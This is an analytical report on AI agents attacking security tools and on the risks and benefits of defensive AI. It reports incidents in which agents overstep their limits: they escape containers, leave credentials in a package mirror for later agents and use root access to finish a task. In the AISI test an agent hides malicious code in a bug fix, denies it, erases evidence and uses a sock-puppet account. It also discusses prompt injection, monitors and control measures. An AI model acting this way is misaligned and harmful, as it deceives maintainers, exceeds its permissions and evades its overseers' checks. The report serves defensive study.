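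Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Agents learn from failures, as hackerbot-claw seemed to do when it broke into the Go list on its fifth attempt. They can also keep partial gains. OpenAI's technical report argues that with several independent controls, agents must get past all of them at once. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of beating each of two controls, an agent that must beat both at once has about a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in 1,000 attempts. But an agent that can beat one, save what it gained and then attack the other has about a 40 percent chance with 1,000 attempts on each. OpenAI's own agents worked more like the second case, because they left keys and notes in the package mirror for later agents to use. Wiping shared storage between runs therefore protects against persistence, even if it fixes no flaw.

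### Security tools as targets

Attackers targeted security tools before they had AI agents. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*, which does not mention AI, describes a group that exploited previously unknown flaws in Cisco's identity system and in Citrix products, and points to a trend towards attacking the systems that enforce companies' security policies.

Outsiders can reach a mail gateway much more easily than a scanner that reads only a company's own code, and the reward for compromising a tool depends on its privileges and credentials. Agents make looking for a way in less work, though they don't directly change a tool's exposure or the reward for compromising it. The MONAI Label case suggests that obscurity protects a program less than it used to.

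Exploits for commercial security products may cost more to develop than the Linux exploits did. The agents could read the kernel's full source code, but the makers of most antivirus products and mail gateways keep theirs secret. Agents can still study the finished program, though this is usually harder. Open-source tools such as ClamAV and Trivy lack that protection, but outsiders can help find and fix their flaws.

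### The pace of repair

Defenders are repairing far more flaws than before. Linux kernel releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 catalogued flaws each. The number passed 1,000 with release 7.0 and 1,500 with release 7.2, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), another Russian report. These figures count flaws fixed rather than added, and the kernel's developers are deliberately cautious in cataloguing flaws, so the increase is not evidence that Linux has become less secure.

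The number of new flaws disclosed each month across all software also rose, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and the number rated high-risk rose from 131 to 350, according to Google figures cited in The Hacker News's article on the Linux run. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 974 flaws in September.

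Reviewers are struggling to keep up. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes kernel maintainers as saying they are "completely overwhelmed". One developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, stopped reviewing most code outside his own areas because of the volume of AI-generated changes. However, in November Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, passed on a report that fixes in one part of the kernel were arriving faster than new flaws. He thought most other parts had not reached that point.

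A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. MONAI Label's maintainers added a fix to the source code on 19 October, but a month later they still had not released a corrected version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that CISA has since listed the flaw and told federal agencies to patch it. Until a corrected version is available, users can turn on the login and block outside access.

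Larger projects also need time to deal with flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a coalition spent two months dealing with critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Two security companies had found the flaws independently, so an attacker might have found them in that time too.

Security tools that update automatically, such as Microsoft Defender, are often patched sooner than this. Mail gateways that wait for an administrator to update them, and sandboxes on servers that must restart to load a new kernel, stay exposed for longer. Defenders are therefore slow mainly at releasing and installing fixes, and the delay affects some tools much more than others.

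### Three reasons an agent attacks a safeguard

An agent may attack a safeguard because an attacker told it to, because an attacker has taken over a defender's agent, or because the safeguard blocks an ordinary task.

The MONAI Label agents were working for an attacker. They started outside the universities' networks with no credentials, and the defences against them are the same as those against a human intruder.

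A hijacked agent is already inside its owner's systems, with whatever access the owner gave it. AI Now's Friendly Fire attack hijacked coding agents, and the attackers who altered Trivy's editor extension tried to do the same. OpenAI saw agents diverted without an attacker. It lists messages between agents among the causes of the July incident because they led other agents away from their assigned goals. An attacker who could write to the agents' message board might have been able to divert them too.

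An agent can also attack a safeguard without anyone wanting it to. In OpenAI's hacking test, the 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This suggests most agents turned to the board when the intended route didn't work. Agents on hard tasks also had more time to find the board, since those tasks take longer. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to take part.

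These agents had been asked to hack something, though not the mirror. OpenAI also found an example in its training records that began with a more ordinary task. A model had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The model found that its browser had root privileges and used them to change the time directly. It was rewarded for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one training run for the model that did most of the hacking in July, this kind of probing increased as training went on.

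The reason for an attack determines which remedies can work. In early experiments, OpenAI's agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when the company ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This measure is easy and effective against an agent that interferes with infrastructure while doing its job, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can write different instructions.

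### The AI Security Institute's test

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports on a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that AISI had not approved. The exercise used simulated company networks, but AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the models' usual cybersecurity filters to measure what they could do.

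Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts do not show that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model, because AISI did not say that it tested the two models under the same conditions, and one Mythos 5 agent accounted for most of the actions.

That agent spent 34 hours trying to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It had searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a project that had nothing to do with AISI but whose name matched one of the exercise's keywords. It then wrongly assumed that a machine in the simulated network would install the project's next update automatically.

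The agent offered the maintainer a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. The code was designed not to run in a build pipeline, where automated tests might have exposed it. When another person warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, erased evidence from the proposal's history, and used a second account to say the code was fine. The maintainer rejected the proposal, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

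AISI said this was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting" (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The deception was not specifically prompted, but AISI had told the agent to hack and had given it internet access. The case is better evidence that an agent will try to evade automated checks than that it can, because a person spotted the code and the checks were never tested. It also shows how a harmless assignment in a simulation can lead an agent to plan the kind of attack that TeamPCP carried out through Trivy.

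### Known mistakes and Kapoor and Narayanan's view

Many security practitioners think these incidents show carelessness more than a new kind of threat. Much of the record supports them. Hugging Face's workers held powerful credentials while opening strangers' files, the Trivy project left a dangerous workflow in place for months, and MONAI Label required no login. Even OpenAI's agents used a published kernel flaw to escape their container. OpenAI's technical report says that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that limited privileges, isolation and strong authentication remain vital. An ordinary protection worked in the university attack, where 30,000 login attempts failed.

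But OpenAI's agents also found several unknown flaws in Artifactory, a widely used commercial product, that no user could have patched in advance. Known mistakes also become more dangerous when agents can search for them continuously. A company might once have left a bad setting in place for years without consequence because nobody looked for it.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the practitioners and those who see mainly a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. They agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they do not think decades-old security practice is enough for agents that keep improving. They want more spending on control, which limits what agents can do regardless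 of their aims, and expect it to help more than the same spending on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the Hugging Face incident is convincing, since OpenAI later removed the mirror that the agents had used. Six days after they published the essay, another OpenAI model escaped through a fault in DNS filtering despite the company's new precautions, which supports their warning as well. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

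They take some comfort from how visible the incidents were. In their view, agents have shown this behaviour publicly while they are still far from causing serious harm and are bad at hiding it. The AISI agent fits this description, because it tried to cover its tracks and failed. But the evidence is biased, because agents that hid their actions well would not appear in it.

This kind of control also applies only to agents whose owners want to control them. A company can use it to restrain its own agents, including hijacked ones, but the operator of the MONAI Label attack would have no reason to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is plausible that better agents will favour attackers over defenders, but say nobody can be certain yet.

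### Does the risk rise?

Autonomous agents have made it easier to find flaws, which probably raises the chance of a break-in for any tool that processes strangers' files or code. The increase is likely to be largest for tools that share a kernel with other systems or receive fixes slowly, and smaller for tools that run on hardened systems and update quickly.

Expected loss depends on both the chance of a break-in and the damage it does. If agents made a break-in ten times as likely, a company could offset the increase by cutting the damage from each one to a tenth. Removing a cloud key from a scanner's job might achieve that, but the damage is harder to limit for a mail gateway, which will always hold mail worth stealing.

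Nobody has published a count of attacks by agents on security tools, so the size of any increase is unknown. The attacks on Trivy and OpenAI's package mirror show that agents can take part, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

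## Whether more defensive automation lowers the risk

If AI agents make break-ins more likely, defenders can respond by adding more automated security tools, including AI agents of their own. Each new tool may stop some attacks, but it also gives attackers another program to break into.

### When a tool removes more risk than it adds

A security tool is worth having if it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose a company has a break-in every five years on average, and each one costs $1 million. That is an average loss of $200,000 a year, so a scanner that stops half of the break-ins saves $100,000 a year. But the scanner holds a credential for the company's servers. If attackers have a 1 percent chance each year of taking over the scanner, and a takeover would cost $5 million, the scanner adds an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The company is $50,000 a year better off, before counting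 the price of the scanner and the work of handling false alarms.

Now suppose AI agents make it three times as likely that someone takes over the scanner, but leave other attacks unchanged. The scanner then adds an expected loss of $150,000, which is more than it saves. If agents triple both kinds of attack, the scanner saves $300,000 and is still worth having. Its value therefore depends less on how much agents increase attacks overall than on whether they increase attacks on the scanner faster than the attacks it stops.

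Removing the scanner's credential would make the automation a net benefit again. If a takeover then cost $500,000, even the tripled risk would add only $15,000 a year to expected losses.

Real companies rarely have such numbers. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI works for cyberattack or defense.

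### Independent layers and common-mode failure

Two layers of defence are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the other more likely to fail. If two independent layers each stop 90 percent of attacks, the second stops 90 percent of those that get past the first, so 1 percent get through both.

Real layers often share a part, such as an update service, a login system or a file parser. A common-mode failure is one fault that disables several safeguards at once because they share a part. Suppose both layers depend on a part that fails 5 percent of the time. While it is down, every attack gets through. The rest of the time, 1 percent do. The total is

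0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or about 6 percent, six times as many as with independent layers.

| Defence | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| One layer, no shared part | 10% |
| Two independent layers | 1% |
| Two layers that share a part | about 6% |
| Three layers that share a part | about 5% |
| Two layers that share a part, and a separate one that stops only half of attacks | about 3% |

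A third defensive layer, even a good one, adds little if it depends on the same component as the first two. A mediocre layer that doesn't depend on that component halves the number of successful attacks. This calculation assumes that the shared component fails at random. An attacker who knows how to disable it will do that first, making every layer that depends on it useless.

It is harder to judge whether more defensive automation lowers the risk when the tools use language models, because the models may share a tendency to make the same mistakes. In the Friendly Fire experiment, one planted text got past both the coding agent and the classifier that was supposed to check the agent's commands. Two models that were trained on similar data and read the same text are unlikely to fail independently.

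### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Falcon, its endpoint protection program for Windows. By CrowdStrike's account, one rule relied on a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory, and because this part of the program ran in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike had checked the rules with an automatic validator before release, but a bug in the validator let them pass.

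CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

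Fewer than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers crashed, but the damage was great because large organisations depended on those computers and lost many at once. A backup server protects a company against a broken disk in the main server, but if both ran Falcon, both could crash.

Some customers had stayed on an older version of Falcon to avoid faulty updates, but this did not help because the setting covered only the program, not the detection rules. CrowdStrike has since begun to release rules in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive them. If the first few computers crash, the company can stop the release before the rest get the update, but the last computers to get it wait longer for protection against new attacks.

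The outage gives a sense of how much damage a single fault can do when many organisations run the same privileged tool. It can't be used to estimate how often attackers could cause something similar, because no attacker was involved.

### AI Now's case for holding back

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and it wants governments that are adopting them to reconsider. It believes that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they are designed, and that further training will not fix this. A second agent checking the first would probably be vulnerable too.

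AI Now considers human approval an unreliable safeguard because tired or hurried people stop checking. It also argues that taking away an agent's tools is not enough if an automated pipeline processes the agent's output without sanitizing it or if anyone uses that output to make security decisions.

This last condition is too strict for many organisations, because almost everything a security tool produces informs a security decision. Planted text can mislead a model that only ranks alerts, as the tests with poisoned logs showed, but a company with more alerts than its staff can read has to weigh that risk against leaving most of them unread. AI Now's experiment did not test a model that only advises.

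AI Now's advice is most persuasive for systems such as power grids, where one wrong action could injure people and operators already have slower, more predictable ways to respond.

### OpenAI's case for going further

OpenAI drew nearly the opposite lesson from the July incident. It argues in its technical report that criminals and governments will soon deliberately use groups of cooperating agents, whatever defenders decide, and that defenders will need to use AI more widely too.

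Its best argument is that systems change quickly. A company may set up its network correctly and then accidentally open a gap through several small changes that each looked harmless. If the gap opens a week after a yearly test by human experts, it may go unnoticed until the next one. Agents that continually attack their own company's systems might find it before an outsider does, and they should get better at this as models improve.

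OpenAI recommends that companies use several independent controls for each purpose rather than trust these agents or any other single control. It also warns that attackers will target the controls themselves. Some of the protections OpenAI is adding do not depend on a language model's judgement. For instance, independent firewalls enforce the limits on its research network, and a compromised service should not be able to change them. OpenAI is also setting decoys. No legitimate program has a reason to touch a decoy, so contact with one is a strong sign of an intruder.

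The evidence for OpenAI's AI controls is less solid. OpenAI ran its auto-review system on some records of the July attacks and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These were early tests on a known incident, and a flag helps only if it leads to action. Staff received an alert in June but let the run continue, and in September the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI also sells the kind of model it wants defenders to use.

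AI Now and OpenAI agree that a model's own judgement can't be the barrier that keeps attackers out. They disagree over whether the controls around a model can limit the harm enough to make the model worth using. OpenAI's record before July supports AI Now, since the company had several controls and its agents got around them through one shared package mirror. But that failure did not depend on using AI for defence, because a badly placed mirror would have been just as dangerous in a network with no defensive agents.

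### Hugging Face's experience

The best-known case of AI helping defenders during an attack by AI agents is probably the one Hugging Face reported. The company was already using language models to sort signals from its monitoring systems, and it says connections between several of these signals revealed the intrusion.

Hugging Face's staff then gave the attackers' action log, which had more than 17,000 events, to a set of analysis agents to find out what the intruders had done. The agents put the events in order, listed the traces that could identify the same attacker elsewhere, worked out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The claim is plausible, because a person who spent one minute on each event would need about seven working weeks. The speed mattered because a stolen credential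 can stay useful to an intruder until someone works out that it needs replacing.

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, but the material contained real attack commands and code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the attackers' data and the credentials in it from leaving the company.

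These refusals were close to a common-mode failure. A company with accounts at several AI providers can lose all its backups just when it needs one if every provider filters out attack code. Attackers can also trigger such filters on purpose, as the people behind the Shai-Hulud worm did. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. It says that it does not oppose safety measures on hosted models and has told the providers about the problem.

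Defenders can lose access to a hosted model for other reasons too. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By early July, when they were writing, the order had in effect disabled both models for all customers. They argue that the European Union should invest in its own AI defences and depend less on American models.

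Hugging Face's account describes a single case and comes from the victim. The company compared its speed with how long such work normally takes, not with a second team working without AI. It published no figures for alerts that the models wrongly dismissed or for mistakes in the reconstructed timeline. The agents also spread for a weekend despite the AI triage. The account is good publicity for Hugging Face, whose business is built on openly available models, because it describes one of them succeeding where closed models refused.

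The reported refusals are more credible than the reported time savings, because Hugging Face could observe the refusals directly and had to change its plans in response. Nothing suggests that the attackers' text misled the analysis agents, but a defender who copies the method should give such agents only read-only tools.

### Anthropic's free scanner

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service in which its strongest models search open-source projects for flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), a project's core maintainers must ask to join. They supply a file that sets up a container with the project and everything it needs. An agent examines the code inside that container without internet access, and the maintainers receive the results by email. The service had received 116 requests to add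 or change projects by the next day.

The agent needs few privileges for this, because it reads public code and doesn't need a key that would let it change the project. If a hostile comment misleads it, the most likely harm to the project is that it overlooks a flaw or reports one that doesn't exist. Anthropic carries more of the risk, because it runs code from many outside projects on its own systems. Setting up a container usually requires downloading other software, so that step probably needs a network connection even though the examination does not. The protection therefore depends on how well the two steps are separated.

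The reports are sensitive because a description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. Projects can provide an encryption key for the emails, but they don't have to.

Nobody at Anthropic reviews the reports before they go out, so the maintainers have to check them. Anthropic acknowledges that some will be false alarms, so it does not impose the usual 90-day deadline, after which a finder may publish a flaw whether or not the maintainers have fixed it. The deadline can apply if a person later confirms the report.

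In an older programme, outside security firms help check the flaws that Anthropic's models find before maintainers hear about them. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects through this programme and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). The Hacker News gives a higher total for early October, just over 6,000 reported flaws, so the two counts probably cover different reports. Either way, removing human review speeds up only the search for flaws, which is already faster than the repairs.

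The scanner's main drawback is that it takes up maintainers' time. It still passes the test for most projects because it adds little that an attacker could take over. That would change if a project sent the reports straight to a coding agent with permission to edit and publish the software, because no person would have checked the report or the fix.

Britain's NCSC doubts that searching for new flaws should come first. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the agency advises organisations to ask first what they want to achieve, and says they still need patching, a record of the systems they own, and human experts.

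### Shirudo

Shirudo, open-source software that OpenAI and Cisco released in November 2026, needs far more privilege. It protects Linux machines from a flaw until their owners can install a proper fix. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) explain in *shirudo* that large groups of machines often wait a long time for patches and restarts, while security fixes increasingly need to reach them immediately. Both work at Isovalent, the Cisco company that built the software Shirudo is based on.

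The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes how an AI agent looks for a flaw or starts from a published one, reproduces the attack, and writes a small program called a shield to block it. The agent then tests whether the shield stops the attack and lets normal requests through. Staff can see what the shield would block before they switch it on. Each machine downloads the shield and checks its digital signature before loading it, and the shield is meant to be removed once the real patch arrives. In one controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's Codex blocked an attack called Java4Shell.

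Many of the shields use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Linux first checks each program and rejects it if it might run forever or reach memory it shouldn't. A faulty shield is therefore much less likely to crash a computer than CrowdStrike's update was, but the check is not perfect. In 2024 Red Hat warned that CrowdStrike's Linux product, which used eBPF, could crash machines with a certain kernel version because of a bug in the kernel. A shield that passes the check can also cause other failures, for example by blocking an operation that a payment system needs. If a company has sent that shield to every machine, payments will stop everywhere at once, even though the kernel is working normally.

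The signature confirms who released a shield and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the shield is correct, and it would not help if attackers took over the release process, as they did with Trivy. Anyone who could sign shields could put code into the kernel of every machine that accepts them.

An operator is supposed to approve each shield, but Cisco writes that a shield starts blocking "when the evidence says it's safe". Most of that evidence comes from tests that the agents ran. An agent that misunderstands a flaw may write a shield and a test that both miss the same part of it, and the operator would see the test pass. The operator's approval is a more independent check if the operator also runs tests that the agent did not write and tries the shield on a few machines first.

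Shirudo makes the most sense when attackers are already using a flaw and no patch is ready. MONAI Label's users were in that position for at least a month. A risky temporary shield may then be better than leaving the system exposed or switching it off. Running an agent's code in the kernel is harder to justify for a minor flaw with a patch due in a few days.

### What governments advise

Government agencies accept AI agents in security work but want to limit what the agents do unsupervised. The most cautious advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote with CISA, the NSA, Britain's NCSC and the Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access.

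One of the agencies' examples is an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee doesn't have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. The agencies recommend overlapping layers of security and running agents where they cannot write to logs. They also suggest requiring several agents to agree before taking a moderate-risk action, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model.

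Isolating a server or dismissing an alarm is not a low-risk task, so a strict reading of this advice would keep agents out of much security work. The directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), published later in May, is more encouraging. It lists many uses, from ranking alerts to carrying out response plans, on condition that a person approves any action with a large effect. It says automatic actions should be narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It also warns that defensive AI "is itself a target" and tells organisations to test how their security work would continue if the AI failed or an attacker took it over. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) presents a version dated 12 August, co-authored by the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies but not by CISA or the NSA.

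The two positions are compatible if organisations start with agents that only read and advise, and let them act later. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended roughly this after the Hugging Face intrusion. It thought agents could greatly strengthen defenders, but advised starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy only as confidence grows. The NCSC also published interim advice on 20 August, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises as sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access.

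CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre published voluntary guidance in October for companies that test advanced models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they warned against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems, and wanted both people and AI to test the controls. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that month that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because the tests produce so many records. People can't read them all, but they can check a sample and set fixed limits, such as a blocked network connection, that work even when the monitor misses something.

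The most recent American advice, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026), concerns attackers' agents. The agency says it has responded to numerous incidents involving Cairn and similar tools at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. It finds that these tools use familiar methods at greater speed and scale, which makes layered defence even more important. For security tools, it recommends that defenders collect logs on a separate platform protected from tampering and watch for tools that someone has disabled. CISA also says that appliances facing the internet should have access only to the internal resources they need, which would limit the damage from a compromised mail gateway.

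GAO sets out options for policymakers without choosing among them. One is to keep a rule-based or manual fallback for critical security work in case the AI fails. This fallback would be an independent layer if it shares no components with the AI and staff still know how to do the work. GAO therefore also lists maintaining employees' current security skills. A stricter option would keep autonomous AI out of consequential functions until someone has certified it.

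Britain also plans to make defensive agents more common. According to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*, the NCSC's proposed Cyber Shield would give organisations across the country standard AI agents, some to look for weaknesses and others to defend. Small organisations that could not build such tools would benefit, and a lesson from one attack could quickly protect everyone. But a prompt injection that worked against one standard agent might work against all of them, and a bad update could spread as CrowdStrike's did. Releasing updates in stages would reduce the risk from bad updates. The risk from prompt injection is harder to reduce without giving up some standardisation, for instance by having hospitals and power companies keep at least one safeguard that runs on different software.
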